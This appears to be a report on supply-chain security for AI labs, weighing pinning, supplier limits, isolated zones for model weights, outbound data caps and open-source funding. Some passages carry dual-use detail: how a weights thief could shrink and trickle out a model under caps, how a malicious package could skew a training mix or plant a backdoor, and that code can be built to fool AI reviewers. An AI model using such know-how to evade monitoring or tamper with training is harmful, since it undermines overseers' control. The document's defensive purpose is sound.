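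Trusted publishing removes the permanent passwords that attackers often steal. But as InfoQ notes, a compromised release job can get credentials for every package connected to its repository. This may be why the TanStack attacker could infect 42 packages within minutes.

### Credentials that expire

A stolen credential is less useful if it expires soon. According to the OpenJS Foundation, which supports JavaScript projects, npm has withdrawn its permanent tokens and now limits new publishing tokens to 90 days. A 90-day limit would have been too long to stop the March attack on LiteLLM, which came five days after the compromise of the Trivy scanner. A credential that expired at the end of each release job would probably have stopped it, unless the malicious scanner had run in the same job and used the credential immediately, as the TanStack attacker did.

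In the October attack on LiteLLM, the attacker used the master key 136 days after it was exposed. A 90-day expiry limit would have disabled the key on 25 August, even though nobody had revoked it. Jensen and Wang write that LiteLLM is now revoking every token for its internal systems and outside services.

A lab can't make an open-source project use short-lived credentials, but it can use them in its own build pipelines. In October, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials within about four and a half hours of the malicious release, according to Martin. In many of these cases, credentials that lasted an hour would have expired before the attacker tried them. An attacker who used them immediately could still have done damage, so the credentials should also have as few permissions as possible.

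### What hindsight leaves out

These tests assume that attackers would have behaved the same way if the controls had been common. If most labs waited seven days, an attacker could write malware that did nothing suspicious for eight. That would give scanners and reviewers longer to find it, but some well-hidden code would go undetected. The recorded attacks and Woodruff's ten also make waiting look more effective than it is, because both sets include only malware that somebody found.

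A control also works only on the machines that have it, and AI agents now install many packages without asking anyone. Adebayo reports Bloom's estimate that agents install close to 350 packages a month on some developers' machines. A rule in the installer or mirror would apply to these installs automatically, while written advice to staff might not.

The author inferred the ratings in the table below from published accounts of the attacks. "Yes" means the control would have stopped the attack as it happened, on a machine where the control was working and nobody had made an exception. "Depends" means the result would have depended on details such as when the lab updated or whether the project published attestations. The ratings cover the affected packages, not container images or the original attack on Trivy.

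| Control | torchtriton | XZ Utils | LiteLLM, March | Axios | TanStack | LiteLLM, October |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All dependencies pinned with hashes, not updated during the attack | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seven-day minimum release age | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Install scripts blocked | No | No | No | Yes | Probably | No |
| Private mirror that copies any package on request | Depends | No | No | No | No | No |
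| Check for expected provenance | Depends | No | Depends | Depends | No | No |
| Short-lived credentials at the supplier | No | No | Probably | Depends | No | Probably |

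## Limiting software suppliers and isolating sensitive machines

Pinning, waiting periods and provenance checks control how a package enters a lab, but almost anyone can still be a supplier. RAND's SL5 rule, which admits only software from the lab itself or an extremely reliable source, would limit the suppliers too. AI labs have published very little about how they would apply such a rule. The best public guide is Google, which has managed outside code centrally for many years.

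### What a limit means in daily work

A lab with strict limits would keep a short list of approved packages and block everything else. It would copy the source code of each approved package into its own repository, have someone review it, and build the installable files itself. An attacker who corrupted only the supplier's build pipeline would then gain nothing. A named staff member would be responsible for following each package's security news and bringing in fixes. When a project needed only a small part of a library, a programmer would write that part instead of importing the library.

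A copy in the lab's repository works like a pinned dependency, so a lab with its own copy of Axios could have kept building software with it throughout the 31 March attack.

Writing a small component in-house can take little work. The malicious mistralai package did not affect LiteLLM because LiteLLM uses its own code to send web requests to Mistral.

### Google's directory for outside code

Google keeps much of its code in one shared repository, and outside code has to go into a directory called third_party. The rule covers compiled files, snippets from the programming site Stack Overflow and even code that engineers are only experimenting with. Its main purpose is to help Google follow the licence of everything it ships, but it also lets staff search all the outside code in one place when a security warning comes.

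Adding a third-party package at Google takes a few hours of work, and a review normally comes within a day, according to Google's *Adding Code to //third_party*. Google's *Get the Code* requires engineers to submit each new package separately, so a package with five dependencies that Google doesn't yet have means six submissions.

The review is fairly light. Google's *Third-Party Reviewers* tells reviewers to expect about a dozen changes a week, most of which take a few minutes. They check the licence, the directory, the descriptive files and whether two full-time employees have signed up as owners, but their checklist doesn't include reading the code for signs of an attack. The security team monitors new packages separately, and engineers must consult it about any package that will process users' content or carries another security risk. Google says this usually doesn't delay a launch, and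 that later changes to a package need no new approval from the third-party reviewers.

It therefore takes the company a few hours to learn what outside code it has and who is responsible for it. Stopping an attack like the one on XZ Utils would take much more work, because the person responsible could import the malicious update in good faith and the third-party reviewers would never see it.

Google's *//third_party Owners' and Users' Responsibilities* requires a package's owners to watch for vulnerabilities, patch them, and stay on a version that the package's developers still support. An owner who wants to stop has to find a successor or delete the package. If a package has no owner, the teams that use it can adopt it, switch to another, remove the code that needs it, or let that code break. Google advises teams that don't want these duties to avoid open-source code altogether.

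A chapter on dependency management from Abseil, Google's project for sharing basic C++ code, describes two imaginary engineers, Alice and Bob. Alice imports an open-source package to finish a demo before her vacation, and Bob agrees to be its second owner. Neither knows how the package works internally. Other teams begin to use it, and eventually Google Search depends on it. By the time a vulnerability forces an upgrade, Alice has changed teams, Bob has become a manager, and deleting the package would break thousands of projects. The chapter says that Google's policies "don't work for these unfortunately common scenarios", but gives no figures for how often they occur.

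An AI lab would also start from a different position than Google, where the overwhelming majority of dependencies in any project are the company's own code. A lab that runs vLLM begins with hundreds of outside packages and has far fewer engineers to take responsibility for them.

### One researcher's request

Suppose a researcher at a lab with strict limits wants a new open-source tool that removes near-duplicate documents from training data. The timings here are guesses, except those Google has published.

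On Monday morning the installer blocks the tool because it isn't on the approved list. The researcher finds an approved alternative, but it is too slow, so she files a request and persuades a colleague to be the second owner. The form includes questions that Abseil recommends asking first. Does the project have tests, and do they pass? How often do its developers make changes that break other people's code? Who will do the upgrades, and how hard would it be to write an equivalent in-house?

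The tool would bring in ten other packages, about average for the popular Python packages Arafat measured. The lab already has seven. Of the other three, one is a 60-line text-formatting helper, which the researcher rewrites in an afternoon. Another is a respected compression library, which needs its own request and its own two owners.

The third package needs a newer version of a numerical library than the one the lab has approved. Google normally allows only one version. Google's *The One Version Rule* explains that a program whose parts need different versions may fail to build, or may use one at random when it runs, and that fixing this can take days or weeks. Google always approves requests to use a second version for less than a month, so the researcher asks for a short exception. A longer one would need a migration plan signed by a director.

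By Thursday an engineer has started rebuilding the tool from source. Its GPU code compiles only with one particular compiler, which takes two days to set up. A security reviewer then reads the tool's 5,000 lines of code at 300 lines an hour, which takes about 17 hours, or two more working days. The reviewer approves it for research machines but not for the training cluster, because the tool opens network connections that nobody can fully explain.

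The researcher can't run the tool until the middle of the second week. They may find within an hour that it doesn't improve the data, and the lab will have spent perhaps 40 hours of staff time on a package that it will delete. This happens often in research, so the lab would do better to let people try new tools in an isolated environment and save the full review for the tools they want to keep.

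### Curated distributions and closed networks

A lab can leave some of this work to a distributor, an organisation that chooses a set of packages, tests that they work together, fixes problems and releases the set as one product. Linux distributions have done this for decades. As Abseil puts it, a user then depends on one version of Red Hat instead of 72 libraries at 72 versions.

The XZ attack is a fair test of this model. The distributors' own checks missed the backdoor, but they release stable versions slowly, so an engineer found it before it reached most servers.

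The same schedule makes distributions a poor source of recent research code. They suit software that changes slowly, such as the operating system and common Python libraries.

Governments go further by using air-gapped networks, which have no connection to the internet. Software reaches them on physical media or through a controlled transfer point. Malicious code has still entered them. In 2008 the agent.btz worm spread from a USB drive into classified US military networks. The military temporarily banned USB drives, and the clean-up reportedly took about 14 months. The Stuxnet worm, which damaged Iranian centrifuges around 2010, also reached machines with no internet connection.

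Getting data out of an isolated network is much harder. Stuxnet didn't need to send data out because its purpose was sabotage, and a package that corrupts a lab's training code wouldn't need to either.

### What strict limits gain and lose

Limiting software suppliers helps mainly by reducing the number of outsiders who can put code into the lab. If each package independently has a 0.1% chance of a malicious release in a year, cutting the number of packages from 1,000 to 300 lowers the chance of at least one malicious release that year from 63% to 26%. The real gain could be smaller, because attackers may most want to corrupt the packages a lab needs most, such as its training framework.

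Reviewing the remaining packages by reading their code is a huge job. The 88 packages that Ding and Stevens counted behind 39 common libraries contain 1.46 million lines of Python, an average of about 16,600 each. At 300 lines an hour, one person would need 55 hours to read an average package and nearly three years to read the whole set, not counting updates. AI models can read much faster, but an attacker can design code to fool them. In practice, calling a package "reviewed" means that somebody has checked it for a few particular problems.

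The most common objection is that strict measures slow research, though RAND's experts disagreed widely about how much they would hurt productivity. The number of requests matters as much as the wait for each one. If 200 researchers each request one new package a month, and each review takes one reviewer a day, the lab needs ten full-time reviewers. Coding agents could push the number of requests well beyond 200 a month.

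People who find the rules too slow will look for ways around them. A researcher can paste a package's code into her own file, or run the experiment on a private cloud account. Pasted code is especially bad for security because it no longer has a name or version that a scanner could match against a vulnerability list. Exceptions can also become habits, as Google found. It used to let engineers keep separate directories for different versions of a package, and people took this as permission to have several versions. Google has since banned such directories for most languages.

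A lab that copies code into a private repository can also miss security fixes. Google's explanation of its one-version rule gives several reasons for this. Developers put most of their security effort into the latest version, and vulnerability lists sometimes leave out older affected versions. Developers also fix bugs without noticing that they matter for security, so no warning appears. The risk grows if the lab modifies its copy, because somebody then has to merge every upstream change by hand. *Third-party source code management* describes a partial remedy in Google's Fuchsia operating system, where staff monitor whether each copy is up to date and notify its owners if it isn't.

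Strict limits also make the remaining suppliers more valuable to attackers. If every leading lab bought its packages from the same vendor, one successful attack on that vendor could reach them all. The total risk might still fall, because a large vendor can afford better security than a volunteer. But large, reputable vendors can still be compromised, as the June 2026 attack on Red Hat's npm packages showed.

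### Replacements written by AI

Deutscher (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* that Anthropic has started replacing some third-party components of its software with internally developed code, as part of a push to make its model weights harder to steal. The company hasn't listed the components or said how much of the new code AI writes, but AI now writes most of the code at leading labs.

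The old argument against replacing third-party software with in-house code was cost. Abseil's chapter says reusing good software is obviously better than rebuilding it, as long as the download isn't malicious. Even then, Google's engineers found it hard to predict which would be cheaper in the long run, and the chapter says they get this wrong more often than not. Coding agents have greatly lowered the cost of writing a replacement. They also lower the cost of maintaining it, but someone still has to decide what it should do and check that it does it.

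Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how many flaws AI-written replacements contain. A widely used library has usually had years of bug reports from people who gave it strange input. A new version starts with no such reports, and nobody outside the lab will file any. If the same model writes the code, the tests and the review, it may miss the same mistake at every step.

One good way to test a rewritten library is to run it and the original on millions of identical inputs and investigate every difference. This misses flaws that both versions share. It also works badly if the lab has left out most of the original's features, which is often the reason for the rewrite.

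Encryption code is particularly risky to rewrite. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (May 2026) described a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library known for its security and used by billions of devices. The company's model Claude Mythos Preview found the flaw and showed that an attacker could use it to forge certificates and, for example, run a convincing copy of a bank's website. If specialists left a mistake like that in a mature library, a lab's private version could easily have one too.

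A company can fix its own code without waiting for outside maintainers. Companies used Claude Security, Anthropic's scanning tool, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in the three weeks after its launch. By contrast, open-source maintainers had patched 75 of 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. The figures aren't directly comparable because they cover different kinds of flaws and different periods, but Anthropic attributes much of the difference to who owns the code.

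Replacing a package with code written by a coding agent removes the risk of a malicious release by the old maintainer but adds a risk of new accidental flaws. This is worthwhile for a progress bar or a settings reader inside a training job, where an outsider has little chance to send it harmful input, but much less so for a program that reads files from strangers. The lab also has to check which packages the coding agent installs, since they may add new suppliers.

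### Assuming that some package will be malicious

A lab can assume that a malicious package will get in somewhere and arrange its network so that the package can do little harm. Researchers would work in an open zone, where they could install almost anything in temporary environments that hold no long-lived credentials. The model weights would sit in a separate zone with very little outside code and no access to public registries. New code would enter this zone only after the lab had reviewed, rebuilt and signed it. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues proposes a similar division.

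Isolating the machines that hold the weights makes strict supplier limits much more practical, since the limits apply only to those machines. Suppose the lab uses 1,000 packages but needs only 50 on the isolated machines. With the same 0.1% annual risk per package, the chance of at least one malicious release among those 50 is about 5% a year. Reading 50 packages of average size would take one person about a year and a half, compared with about 31 years for all 1,000. But the 50 have to include the training framework and GPU libraries, which are far larger than average.

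In the open zone, the most useful control is to block outgoing connections except to approved destinations. The block has to cover DNS queries, which the torchtriton malware used to send out stolen files. Malware can also send files out through approved destinations. If GitHub is on the list, for example, it can upload them to an attacker-controlled account.

In the weights zone, a cap on outgoing data adds a second barrier. Anthropic wants to lower its caps until even an attacker who had taken over much of its systems would struggle to copy the weights before someone noticed. The company also found that setting the caps required it to learn what data normally leaves its systems, which made unusual traffic easier to spot.

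A thief can shrink the weights before sending them by storing each number in half a byte instead of two bytes, which usually makes the model only somewhat worse. A trillion-parameter model then takes up 500 gigabytes, and copying it at one megabyte per second takes under six days instead of 23. If security staff notice the transfer after two days, the thief has about a third of the smaller copy, which isn't a working model.

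Caps on outgoing data are harder to set for the servers that answer customers, because these servers need the weights and must send data constantly. A service that sends 10,000 answers a second, at four kilobytes each, sends 40 megabytes a second. An attacker who could use all of that capacity could copy the full two terabytes of weights in 14 hours. The lab would therefore need a separate cap for each server and a check that the outgoing data consists of answers.

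Separate zones protect much less well against tampering. Training code has to enter the weights zone, so the lab will approve any malicious code inside it unless a reviewer spots it. The Coalition for Secure AI warns that altered source code could give a model a backdoor that reacts to particular inputs, and that flaws in a training framework could stop the weights from updating properly. It also describes a training mixture with 80% of the data from high-confidence sources, 15% from trusted news and 5% from forums. A malicious package could quietly raise the forums' share to 25%. Limits on outbound data would not detect this change because no data would leave the lab.

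The coalition recommends keeping a tamper-proof record of such settings, along with hashes of the training data, and signing each saved copy of the model. A signature proves that nobody has changed the copy since the lab signed it, but it doesn't help if malicious code had already corrupted the training. To check for that, a lab could repeat a small part of the training run with separately built software and compare the results, although GPU calculations often differ slightly from run to run, which might mask a subtle change.

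Research ideas also remain exposed, since they are mostly in the open zone. The separation also depends on how strictly staff enforce the gate. Staff facing a deadline may approve an exception, and after several exceptions the weights zone may contain most of the packages that the lab meant to keep out. Deutscher reports that Amodei wants auditors to test labs' protection of their weights with simulated attacks, which could reveal such gaps.

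### Paying to make suppliers safer

A lab that can't replace its suppliers can pay to make them more secure. AI companies began doing this on a larger scale in 2026.

In January, Anthropic promised $1.5 million over two years to the Python Software Foundation, which runs PyPI, according to *Anthropic invests $1.5 million in the Python Software Foundation* (Willison, 2026). In March, the Linux Foundation announced $12.5 million in grants, to be managed by its Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) and by Alpha-Omega, a fund for securing important projects. It's FOSS's *Anthropic Just Handed Apache $1.5M to Secure the Open Source Stack* lists the seven contributors as Anthropic, AWS, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI.

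Project Glasswing followed in April. It gives selected organisations access to Anthropic's strongest models to find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations. Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing* gives the split of the donations between Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF together and the Apache Software Foundation, which supports many widely used projects. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced another $35 million in credits.

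| Date (2026) | From | To | Amount | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Anthropic | Python Software Foundation | $1.5 million over two years | Money |
| March | Seven companies | Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF | $12.5 million | Money |
| April | Anthropic | Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF | $2.5 million | Money |
| April | Anthropic | Apache Software Foundation | $1.5 million | Money |
| April | Anthropic | Organisations in Project Glasswing | Up to $100 million | Claude credits |
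| August | Anthropic | Organisations that secure open-source projects | $35 million | Claude credits |

Anthropic promised $100 million in credits, about 25 times what it promised in money, excluding its share of the joint grants. The credits cost the company less than their list price, and much of the $100 million may go to large firms that scan their own products.

Credits are most useful for finding flaws, which is no longer the slowest step. By late May, Anthropic had used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and the model had reported 6,202 flaws that it rated high or critical. Experts had checked 1,752 of these and confirmed 1,587, but only 1,094 were as serious as the model had estimated. Fixing a serious flaw took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they couldn't keep up. The 75 patches were counted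 early in the usual 90-day period for fixing a flaw, so the number must have risen since. The August credits are partly for writing patches, which may relieve some of the pressure on maintainers.

AWS says Alpha-Omega's grants have paid for improvements including full-time security engineers, audits and better release tools. If an engineer costs $200,000 a year, the $12.5 million would pay for about 60 engineers for one year, or about one for every 16 projects that Anthropic scanned.

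Such help might have prevented some of the recorded attacks. A second paid maintainer at XZ Utils would have made it much harder to pressure Lasse Collin into sharing control with a stranger. An audit of TanStack's build pipeline could have found the unsafe checks, and with better release tools, LiteLLM might not have needed to store a permanent PyPI password. But an audit of the Axios code would not have protected Jason Saayman from a fake meeting.

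When one lab pays to secure a package, everyone who uses it benefits, including the lab's competitors. This gives each company a reason to let others pay, a problem that joint funds like Alpha-Omega partly solve. The money also tends to go to well-known projects, while a lab's most dangerous dependency may be a small package that few other companies use. Anthropic has promised to scan every open-source package it adopts from now on. That would cover obscure packages too, but not malicious versions that appear after the scan.
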